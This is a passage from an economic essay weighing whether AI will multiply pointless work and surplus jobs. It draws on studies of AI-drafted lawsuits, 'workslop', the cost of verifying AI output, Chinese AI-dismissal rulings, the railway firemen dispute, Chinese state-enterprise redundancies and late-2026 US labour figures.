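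The studies do not prove that AI caused the increase. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said that rising consumer debt could also have sent people to court, and that nobody has shown that AI produced lawsuits that would otherwise not exist. Shah and Levy call their work descriptive. They found AI-generated text in 18 per cent of a sample of complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from early 2026, compared with almost none before 2023. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, though nobody knows how much, given that timing and the concentration of the rise in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work.

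The new lawsuits are not all pointless, either. Someone with a good claim and no money for a lawyer may now get a hearing. The number of cases without a lawyer that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and many of those plaintiffs presumably received something. The share of cases without a lawyer that judges dismissed rose only slightly, from 60 to 63 per cent. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Among complaints that people had drafted freely since ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of those with signs of AI writing and 53.6 per cent of the others. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that the effort of writing a complaint used to filter out weak cases.

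Defence lawyers are the people most likely to be getting more paid work from this. Employment lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her whole case, although he thought a lawyer could have won her something. Somebody had to read all those pages, which helped the client but was mostly useless to society. But neither court study counts lawyers, and defence firms can also use AI to read, so the extra reading may not have created any extra jobs.

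### Checking and repairing what machines produce

Output that is easy to produce with AI can make work for colleagues as well as opponents. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, coined the word **workslop** for memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack "real substance", a phrase quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 per cent had received workslop in the past month and that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve.

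BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent who had received workslop, because applying it to everyone would give $22 million. If an hour of desk work costs about $45, then $186 is around four hours a month for each person affected, or roughly 1 per cent of all desk workers' time. That is a widespread annoyance, but far too little time to fill an economy with pointless jobs.

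Even that 1 per cent is shaky. Respondents judged what counted as workslop, and the survey has no comparison with the bad memos people wrote before AI. BetterUp doesn't subtract the time senders saved. If the sender saves three hours and the recipient loses two, the company still gains an hour. BetterUp also advertises its own remedy on the results page.

Once a bad memo has arrived, repairing it is useful by the employer's test, because somebody needs the information. But the work is avoidable, like the apologies of the man at Graeber's university who had no carpenter to send. An employer that notices the wasted time can buy a better AI system or tell people to stop sending such memos. Repair work should therefore shrink as AI improves, unless people start trusting it with harder documents.

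Checking AI output might last longer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification will become the main limit on economic growth. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of having a person verify the result falls much more slowly. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), attributes this to biology, which fixes the time a person needs to check. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms can automate safely where they can afford to check the output, but competition pushes them to use it even where they can't.

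If checking costs too much, firms may skip it and leave output unchecked instead of hiring many human checkers. Catalini and colleagues call the bad outcome a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while much of it fails to give people what they wanted. "Hollow" here describes the output rather than the jobs. They also expect fewer people to be capable of checking, since junior staff learn judgement by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

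Their argument is theoretical and holds only if checking stays expensive. Ordinary software can already test some kinds of work, such as a calculation or a computer program, and a firm can check a sample instead of everything. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. That is a good reason to keep some human checkers, particularly where mistakes are costly, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

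Whether a particular checker is needed comes down to fairly simple arithmetic. Write *p* for the chance that a document contains a serious error, *d* for the chance that the checker catches it, *L* for the loss if nobody does, and *k* for the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile to the employer if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose 2 per cent of an AI system's loan assessments contain an error that would cost the bank $5,000, and an employee who checks them catches 80 per cent of these errors. Each check saves the bank $80 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes a quarter of an hour and costs $15. If the system improves until only one assessment in 5,000 is wrong, the same check saves 80 cents on average and still costs $15. The check is now pointless, even though the employee is just as careful as before, but the bank may have to continue it if the law requires a human signature.

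Checking can be a ritual even when there are many errors. If the bank gives the employee thirty seconds for each assessment, or if she doesn't know enough to recognise a mistake, *d* is close to zero and so is the value of the check.

This makes it hard to judge Lawrence's prediction that office workers will approve AI decisions and rarely override them. A low override rate can mean that the system makes few mistakes, that the checker misses them, or both. An employer could find out which by planting errors among the documents. If the checker catches the planted errors but almost never finds a real one, he or she is competent and may be unnecessary. If the checker misses the planted errors, the checking provides no protection, whatever the system's error rate.

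*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly supervise a process instead of carrying it out. Some review machine-written content, which can be tedious. Others interpret information and deal with faults, which takes more skill. The study compares these roles with older ones, from nuclear plant operators, whose jobs are well paid and widely considered interesting, to factory machine operators, who often earn less. None of those older jobs is pointless, so supervising a machine is not pointless in itself. The study doesn't measure how many errors the new supervisors catch, so it can't show how much of their checking is useful.

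### More reports, versions and meetings

When a report takes ten hours to write, a manager will ask for it only if it matters. When AI cuts the writing to one hour, the manager may ask for five reports. The writer still saves time, spending five hours instead of ten. But if eight people each spend half an hour reading every report, their combined reading time rises from 4 hours to 20, and the office's total for writing and reading rises from 14 hours to 25.

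Some of the extra reports may be useful, because they contain information that was never worth ten hours of work but is easily worth one. However, the person who orders a report usually doesn't pay for the readers' time. Each report here takes one hour to write and four to read. If it saves the company two hours, it looks worthwhile to the manager, but the company loses three hours overall. By the employer's test, producing and reading that report is pointless. As with the official's filings, the extra reading disappears if the eight colleagues have an AI system summarise the reports, or stop opening them.

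Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, have looked most closely at how work expands with AI. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university's business school, that they followed a 200-person American technology company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees with AI took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts at lunch and in the evening, and some kept several AI agents running during meetings. Often nobody had asked them to do more. Ye described a cycle in which extra output raises expectations until the extra effort becomes normal.

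This is good evidence that AI can make a job busier, drawn from direct observation as well as interviews, but it is weak evidence that the added work is pointless. A designer who starts writing her own code may be doing something valuable, and Ye's account doesn't measure whether the company needed the extra output. Technology workers are also unusually keen to try such tools, so the same may not happen in other offices.

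Some employers are using AI to reduce the same kind of low-value work. *Humans in the Loop* identifies one use as speeding up the growing number of simple tasks that keep workers from more valuable ones. A hospital that uses AI to shorten its paperwork is removing low-value work, though the gain may not last if someone responds by making the forms longer.

Denmark has much broader data. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which updates their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covers 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, surveyed in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8 per cent said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with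 about 17 per cent where employers did promote them. The new tasks included drafting content, reviewing AI output for quality and writing rules for using AI. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of chatbots.

Eighty-five per cent of users said they put the time they saved into other work. The survey doesn't show whether that work was, say, more attention to clients or more slides for a meeting. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and found that by December 2024 using chatbots had changed neither by more than 2 per cent on average. So the new tasks mostly replaced other tasks within the same working week.

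Two later studies add detail to the Danish records, but neither shows what happened to hours or employment across an economy. The Berkeley study suggests that work can spill into breaks and evenings, which an employer's record of hours may miss. The MIT study shows supervision spreading to more kinds of company. The Danish records end before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves. An agent that produces in a night what a chatbot user produced in a week could leave people far more to read, but it could also do that reading for them.

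### When extra tasks become extra jobs

Extra tasks turn into jobs when existing staff cannot absorb them and a machine cannot do them more cheaply. There is little sign of this so far. Employers cut their recruiting teams while applications surged, and the number of federal judges hardly changes. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not add staff relative to those that didn't, even though their workers reported more new tasks. A few companies have surely hired people to review AI output, and some of those jobs may be unnecessary, but none of these studies finds a growing number of pointless jobs.

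The evidence does support a change inside existing jobs. People spend time repairing bad memos and reading filings that produce no result, and some of that time counts as wasted under the employer's test or the social test. Nobody has measured whether AI adds more pointless work than it removes.

Pointless work can increase while jobs disappear. Suppose four analysts each work 40 hours a week, spending 36 on useful work and 4 on reports that nobody needs. AI takes over 27 of each analyst's useful hours but adds 3 hours of reading machine-written memos, leaving each with 9 hours of useful work and 7 hours of pointless work. The team's pointless work has risen from 16 hours a week to 28, but its total work has fallen to 64 hours, which two people could do. If the employer dismisses the other two, the office has more pointless work and half as many jobs. If it keeps all four on full pay, each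 has 24 empty hours a week, and the extra memos do not explain why the employer would pay for those hours.

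## Why employers and governments might pay for people they do not need

If an employer keeps four analysts when two could do the work, the extra salaries are usually paid for by the owners, who earn less profit, or the customers, who pay higher prices. Taxpayers pay if the government owns or subsidises the employer. How long the surplus jobs last depends on whether the people who pay for them notice the cost and can avoid it.

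### Managers who want more staff

In a 1955 essay in *The Economist*, the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson gave one reason for surplus jobs. The essay is known for the remark that work expands to fill the time available, but it is mainly about why offices grow. Parkinson argued that an overworked official would rather have two subordinates than share the job with a rival, and that the three then make work for each other. His main example was the British Admiralty, where the number of officials rose by 78 per cent between 1914 and 1928 while the number of large warships in commission fell by two-thirds. The essay was a satire, and a navy with more complicated equipment may need more officials. But his explanation is plausible wherever managers gain pay or prestige from the number of people under them and somebody else pays the wages.

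The marketing writer Seth Godin thinks AI will reverse this incentive. In *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work*, a blog post from May 2026, he predicts that bosses will gain more status from a small workforce than from a large one. He compares many jobs in big companies to ballast, the dead weight that keeps a boat steady, and expects companies to keep fewer of them, but he offers no data for either prediction.

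Godin also denies that any job stays pointless for long, because whoever pays for it must think it is worth the money, if only for the status it gives the boss. But the boss may not be the one paying. If a department head hires an assistant to look important, the shareholders pay the salary. The job can benefit the head and still be pointless by the employer's test.

There is a little evidence for the change in attitude. At the software company Shopify, anyone who wants to hire must first show why AI can't do the work, according to Gene Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* (2026). But a chief executive would hardly need such a rule if managers had stopped asking for more people. American white-collar employment has fallen since 2023 (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026), though high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. None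 of this shows whether a manager's pay and promotion still depend on headcount. Even if they do, a chief executive who notices the cost can overrule the manager, so status alone is a weak reason to expect surplus jobs to last.

### How much surplus staff a company can afford

Owners who want to keep people face a limit too. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $100 million, a payroll of $40 million and other costs of $50 million, leaving a profit of $10 million. An AI system that costs $1 million a year can do the work of employees who earn a quarter of the payroll. If the company buys the system and dismisses those employees, it saves $10 million in wages and its profit rises to $19 million. If it carries on as before, it gives up $9 million a year in extra profit.

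That may be tolerable until a rival automates. A rival of the same size can dismiss its surplus workers, cut its prices by 9 per cent and still make $10 million while selling the same amount. If the first company matches those prices without automating, its profit falls to $1 million. The performative work that Lawrence forecasts would cost even more, because a company would buy the AI and also keep the people who watch it, so it would only break even at the lower prices.

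How many surplus workers the company can keep depends on how far prices fall and how little profit its owners will accept. Suppose the owners will move their money elsewhere if the company earns less than $6 million a year. If it buys the AI system and prices fall by *p* per cent, it can spend at most $(13 − *p*) million a year on people it doesn't need.

| Fall in prices | Profit if it dismisses all surplus workers | Profit if it keeps them all | Surplus payroll it can afford |
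|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 million | $9 million | All $10 million |
| 9% | $10 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| 13% | $6 million | A loss of $4 million | None |

Strong competition leads to the outcome in the last row, because rivals can keep undercutting each other until they too earn only $6 million. A company avoids this outcome if its customers have no alternative or would find it troublesome to switch. If it can keep its price above its rivals' by 4 per cent of the original price, it can afford to spend $4 million on surplus workers, but its owners could take that money as profit instead.

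In practice, the process takes time because rivals may be slow to automate, and a cautious company may keep people for a year or two in case the AI system fails or business picks up. Taxes, however, encourage companies to replace people. Sperling cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that the United States taxes labour at about 26 per cent and software and equipment at about 5 per cent, which makes replacing people more profitable than it would appear from their wages alone.

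Surplus jobs can last for many years in a company with weak competition or in a publicly funded organisation. They can also last in a competitive industry if a law forces every company to keep them, because no company can then undercut its rivals by cutting those jobs. Customers pay the extra cost, unless they can buy from a country without such a law.

### Making dismissal expensive

Several Chinese courts and arbitration panels have ruled against companies that dismissed workers because of AI. In a Beijing case that officials published in December 2025, a company had replaced a map data collector with AI. According to NPR (2026), the arbitrators said that switching to AI was a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, so the company could not make the worker bear the consequences.

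EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a similar dispute. A quality supervisor named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking the output of AI models until the models took over his tasks. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, which he contested. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or a merger. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that automation was not such a change and that the lower post was an unreasonable offer because of the pay cut. In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the court said companies cannot lay people off or cut their pay unilaterally because of technological progress.

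A Guangzhou court reached the same conclusion about a graphic designer named Wei. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that his employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance and that the court ordered it to pay 35,000 more. The judge said companies should offer other positions or training before they end a contract.

Wei got money rather than his job back, and Zhou had asked for more compensation. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. So these rulings mostly make dismissal more expensive, and it would have to be very expensive to save many jobs until the end of 2031.

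Zhou's employer offered him about a year's pay in severance. If the company in the earlier example paid each surplus worker that much, it would spend $10 million once and save $9 million a year, recovering the money in just over 13 months. Ignoring interest, severance would have to exceed four and a half years' pay to make the dismissals unprofitable over five years.

The company could also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the people who leave. If a tenth of the surplus workers leave each year, 41 per cent of their jobs will be gone after five years. Dismissal law does not prevent this because it protects current employees rather than future applicants.

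The duty to offer another position could produce a few pointless jobs. An employer with no real work for someone like Zhou might find it easier to give him a job with equal pay and little to do than to fight him in court. None of the three cases describes this, and the job too would end when he left.

### Requiring a person in the process

A law that requires human involvement protects the position as well as the person in it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring and for judging whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and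 until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For uses such as hiring, the duties will therefore apply for about four of the five years to the end of 2031.

The Act may not keep many people employed, because it does not generally require a person to review every decision. Suppose a bank receives a million loan applications a year and each review takes ten minutes. The bank would need about 100 full-time reviewers to check every application, but only one to check one in a hundred.

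Professional licences have a similar limit. Many countries let only a qualified engineer approve the structure of a building. This protects the engineer's job, but not the jobs of the assistants who prepare her drawings. If AI does the calculations and drawings, she may be able to approve ten times as many buildings without them.

Liability gives employers another reason to keep a person involved. *The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that many jobs include decisions for which a human must take responsibility. Replacing whole white-collar jobs would therefore require changes in regulation and in who bears the risk when something goes wrong. An engineer who could lose her licence has a strong motive to find out whether the software is reliable, so her approval may be useful even if she rarely changes a drawing. If she signs without looking, her work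 is pointless by the social test but still useful by the employer's test, because the company cannot build without her signature.

Experiments and field data suggest that human reviewers change outcomes, though not always for the better. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, which probably helped.

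The broader evidence is less favourable to reviewers. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results where people had been better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI had been better. If that pattern holds in offices, a reviewer who helps today could become a hindrance as the system improves. The reviewer would then do less damage by approving everything, but the review would no longer check anything. The experiments covered particular tasks and earlier systems, so they don't show when a given bank or hospital will reach that point.

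### Firemen on locomotives without fires

American railways kept workers they did not need for decades because of an agreement with a union. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire. The first diesel passenger trains of the early 1930s had no fire, and some ran with only a driver in the cab. After the firemen's union threatened a strike in 1935, one railway agreed to put firemen on its diesels, and most of the others accepted a similar rule in 1937.

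The rule looked cheap at the time. Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, written around 1960, reports that the union expected it to create about 700 jobs and that its estimated cost was $445,000 a year. The main railways had 218 diesel locomotives and 43,624 steam ones when the rule was adopted, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985). By 1960 diesels had taken over, and the rule covered tens of thousands of jobs.

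A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that thousands of railway firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. When a national strike threatened the following year, Congress imposed binding arbitration, which Time described as the first it had imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railways abolish most of the roughly 30,000 jobs at stake but allowed the union to keep a tenth of the freight and yard jobs in each district. Firemen with more than ten years' service could stay, and many with less could transfer to other work. By the railways' count, about 18,000 firemen had gone within two years.

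The award then expired and the dispute went on. Around 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in September 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Presidential Emergency Board No. 208 advised the railways to let these jobs disappear as people left, citing deregulation and growing competition from lorries. Conrail, a freight railway, had already agreed this with the union. The advice did not bind the other railways, and the union still said that trains needed firemen.

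It had some grounds for saying so, because firemen watched the track, could relieve the driver and learned to drive by working beside him. A Canadian royal commission rejected the first two arguments in the 1950s because a freight train already had another crew member in the cab who could keep a lookout or stop the train. When Canadian Pacific's firemen went on strike in 1958 to keep their jobs, other crew members kept the trains running and the strike collapsed in three days. The training argument was stronger. From 1972, the American railways had to employ enough firemen to supply future drivers, so some of the remaining firemen were useful to them. A company that automates its junior office work could have the same reason to keep a few trainees who produce little.

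The railways took about seven years after the end of steam to remove 60 per cent of the jobs at stake in 1963, and some of the rest lasted another two decades. A strong union can therefore preserve unneeded jobs for longer than the five years considered here. But the railways had accepted the rule before it cost them much, and an office employer that already knows what AI can do is unlikely to accept a similar one.

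### Surplus workers in Chinese state enterprises

China's state enterprises kept many workers they did not need. They traditionally provided lifetime jobs, housing, schools and medical care, so anyone who lost their job could also lose most of their social services. *Redundancies in Chinese State Enterprises* (Sheehan, Morris and Hassard, 2000) reports a government commission's estimate from May 1997 that the enterprises had 54 million surplus workers, close to half their workforce. *Labour Market Aspects of State Enterprise Reform in China*, published by the OECD, gives a much lower estimate of 20 to 25 per cent of the enterprises' industrial jobs. Part of the difference may come from the definition of "surplus", because an enterprise needs more workers to run at full capacity than to maximize profit.

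Sheehan and colleagues interviewed 28 directors and senior managers at eight Chinese metal producers between 1995 and 1997. Many large enterprises had moved surplus workers into subsidiaries that ran shops, hotels, restaurants and travel agencies. One director had moved 70,000 of the 120,000 people on the main production line into service companies. Some of these people presumably did useful work, but these markets became crowded as every state enterprise tried the same thing. Local governments could also make a healthy enterprise hire workers whom another had laid off, or take over a failing one. The authorities feared unrest, and a director in the capital said the company could not have "workers on the streets in Beijing of all places".

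The arrangement ended because it cost too much. *Labour Market Aspects of State Enterprise Reform in China* explains that the government reformed gradually out of concern for social stability, until the burden of loss-making enterprises forced it to speed up. *China's Labor Market Performance and Challenges* (Brooks and Tao, 2003) reports that employment in state enterprises fell from 76.4 million in 1995 to 39.5 million in 2001. Some of those jobs still existed but were no longer counted as state employment because the enterprises had become shareholding companies. Brooks and Tao put layoffs from state and collective enterprises at 25.5 million between 1998 and 2001.

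The South China Morning Post gives a much higher figure of 60 million lost jobs between 1998 and 2002. That is closer to the total fall of 55.5 million in employment at state and collective enterprises between 1995 and 2001, which includes the relabelled jobs. Brooks and Tao estimated that even after these cuts, state enterprises had 10 to 11 million workers they did not need.

This is the best historical support for Lawrence's claim that unelected politicians will keep people in work to stay in power, but it also suggests they may not be able to afford it for long. China's government had strong political reasons to protect these jobs and direct control over the employers, yet it let tens of millions of them disappear within a few years. It might have waited longer if the enterprises had been profitable. In an AI boom, output would grow, and a government that could tax the gains might keep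 surplus workers much longer, as some oil states do on their public payrolls.

### Creating jobs on purpose

Governments can also pay for new jobs. In *On AI*, an essay of 20 November 2026, Sperling argues that if AI destroys many jobs, the United States should aim for full employment instead of sending everyone cash or shares in AI companies. He thinks relying on universal payments undervalues the purpose and company people find in work, and would use up money that could create jobs. Full employment also raises wages, because workers with several offers can hold out for better pay.

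Sperling wants the government to fund care, teaching and other services that people already lack. His earlier essay notes that American schools have one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils and that 8 million pupils attend schools without a counsellor. He suggests the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. That would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half as much as the universal basic income proposed by presidential candidate Andrew Yang.

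The comparison makes the jobs look cheaper than they are, because Yang's payments would go to far more people. A job costs more per person than a modest cash payment. Sperling acknowledges that this was already true in the 1930s, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed. President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques could be much cheaper than running work programmes, which had to transport, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt chose the programmes anyway, to preserve the "self-respect" of the unemployed.

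Two AI companies have emphasized money more. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a certain level. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) concentrates on financial support because that is the easier problem, but also calls for society to keep looking for ways to maintain full employment.

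The usual objection to public job creation is that it turns into make-work. Sperling replies that the Civilian Conservation Corps worked on national parks and other New Deal programmes delivered books to remote areas, rather than paying people to dig ditches. He also cites data showing that people who joined the Corps lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. These benefits are a good argument for helping the unemployed in this way, but a programme could improve its workers' health and later earnings while producing nothing anyone wanted.

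The social test is a better guide, provided that only the benefits to other people count. Suppose the government pays a woman $75,000 a year to look after disabled people, and her help is worth $60,000 to them and their families. If she left a job where she produced $75,000 worth of goods, society loses $15,000. If she would otherwise have been unemployed, society gains $60,000 worth of care, minus whatever her free time was worth to her. The job can therefore be worth creating during mass unemployment even though it would not be worth its wage in normal times. Society would gain nothing if the government paid her the same wage to dig a ditch that nobody wanted.

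Useful services can still contain pointless jobs. A school counsellor who spends most of the week filling in forms to justify her funding may help very few pupils. Local governments might also use the new money to pay existing staff, which would create no jobs, so Sperling would require them to maintain their current spending.

The risk of make-work is greater with a job guarantee, a government's promise to employ anyone who wants a job, because the number of jobs depends on how many people are out of work, not on how much work needs doing. If a million people lose their jobs in one winter, the government has to find them something to do by spring, which is too soon to train them all as carers. Many would also leave as soon as a private employer made a better offer. That matters little if they are planting trees, but it is a serious problem for disabled people who depend on a familiar carer.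 According to Sperling, about 40 per cent of the workers who support people with intellectual and developmental disabilities already leave within a year.

A programme that starts from unmet needs, as Sperling's does, can avoid much of this, but it can't promise everyone a job. He accepts that not every displaced worker can or wants to move into care. The programme also depends on people continuing to prefer human help. If a machine could one day do the same work for less and the people receiving it did not mind, the government would be paying carers mainly to keep them employed. Sperling expects many people will still want a human teacher or carer even when a machine can sound the same.

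## What the labour figures show

Labour statistics should show some trace if most people were already not needed for production, or if employers were keeping large numbers of people they did not need. But several of the best-known measures would move the same way under both forecasts. The table assumes that AI keeps improving and that employers use it widely, and sets out what would follow under each forecast and under a third possibility, useful new work.

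| Measure | Pointless jobs spread | Most people become obsolete | People move into useful new work | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Low | High, unless wages fall far enough to keep people in work | Low, apart from people between jobs | Only if it is high. A low rate fits all three |
| Hiring of young workers | Holds up, even in office work that AI can do | Falls in exposed work first, then everywhere | Falls in some occupations and rises in others | Yes, if the figures cover every occupation |
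| Office employment | Steady or rising | Falls | Could go either way | Partly. A fall counts against pointless jobs |
| Wages after inflation | Hold up | Stagnate or fall, because machines are cheaper | Rise, especially in new occupations | Partly, but inflation and recessions also move them |
| Output per worker | Rises if output grows | Rises | Rises | No |

Output per worker can rise even when a firm pays idle people, as in the last row. Suppose ten people produce 100 units a week, or 10 each. Output per worker doubles if the firm dismisses five of them and still produces 100 units, if all ten stay and work hard to produce 200, or if a better machine lets five produce 200 while the other five sit idle. Productivity would stay flat only if the firm kept everyone and produced no more than before, which is also what happens at a firm that has not found a use for AI.

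### Jobs and unemployment in late 2026

The US economy lost a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent and that hourly wages were 3 per cent higher than a year earlier.

A fall of 6,000 is too small to mean anything by itself. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official report for October, says a monthly change must reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant. Revisions can also be larger than the changes people argue about. The Bureau first put September's gain at 29,000 jobs, then raised it to 60,000, and a month later cut it to 3,000. Averages are more reliable. Gould's *A weakening labor market* calculates that employers added an average of 47,000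 jobs a month over the three months to November. The average for the year before October was 48,000, so hiring had been slow for more than a year and did not suddenly stop in November.

Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. This could be a sign that workers are becoming unnecessary, which the unemployment rate would not show because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But people also leave when they retire, and the other figures do not suggest that many are giving up. The share of the population with a job was 59.3 per cent in October, much the same as in January, and did not change in November. About 6 million people wanted a job but were not looking for one, including 448,000 who had stopped looking because they believed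 there were no jobs for them. Neither number had changed much.

Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong". He thinks employers cannot add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. But wage growth slowed slightly, from 3.1 per cent in October, and was below inflation of 3.7 per cent. If a shortage of workers were the whole explanation, employers should be bidding up wages to attract workers from each other. Employers seem to have become less eager to hire while fewer people were available. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links their caution to high interest rates and inflation.

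AI does not obviously explain the November figures. The largest loss Rainey reports was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where chatbots can do little of the work, while health care added 17,000 jobs. Finding an effect of AI requires looking at particular occupations over several years.

### The missing office jobs

The strongest sign of change in offices comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown's summary of the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The number had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

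The 700,000 figure is firmer than the 1.5 million because it comes from comparing two counts. The 1.5 million depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old pace, which nobody can check. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so a count that begins in April 2023 may start near an unusual peak.

Even the firmer number shows a slow decline. The loss of 700,000 jobs over three and a half years is about 2 per cent of white-collar employment, or 0.6 per cent a year. At that pace, another million jobs, about 3 per cent of the total, would be lost by the end of 2031. The decline could speed up as AI improves, but if the present trend continued, most white-collar jobs would still exist in five years.

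The researchers think the decline comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The official industry figures are more encouraging. Professional and business services gained 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. That category includes law and consulting, but also temporary staff, cleaners and waste collectors. Of the 70,000 jobs it added in October, 33,000 were in professional, scientific and technical services, so some of the recovery is in office work. But information companies lost 33,000 jobs between August and October, and financial firms lost 13,000. The long decline may have paused in some kinds of office while continuing in others.

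The Bureau expects some of the largest office occupations to keep shrinking. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck looked at the ten biggest occupations with high exposure to AI. Half of them are what Heck calls gateway jobs, such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service agent, from which people without much experience move up to better-paid work. The Bureau projects falling demand for all five over the next decade.

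### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employers that want fewer staff usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so the effects of AI should appear first among people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

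They found no widespread job losses for workers of all ages together. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. Smith (2026), summarising Pew Research Center research in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, adds that job growth in such occupations was stronger for men than for women, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

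The results for people aged 22 to 25 are much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both sets had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89 and the other 110. The paper's best-known finding is the 19 per cent gap between these numbers, which is how far young employment in the exposed occupations has fallen behind the rest. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from job losses in the exposed ones.

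The gap has grown by about 4 points in a year, from 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Workers with more experience show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are pushing more of them out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask the AI system Claude to do. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the paper, suggests an explanation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that depend on written, standardised knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. New graduates have mainly textbook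 knowledge, which a language model can also supply, but someone who has spent twenty years calming angry clients has learned things that nobody has written down.

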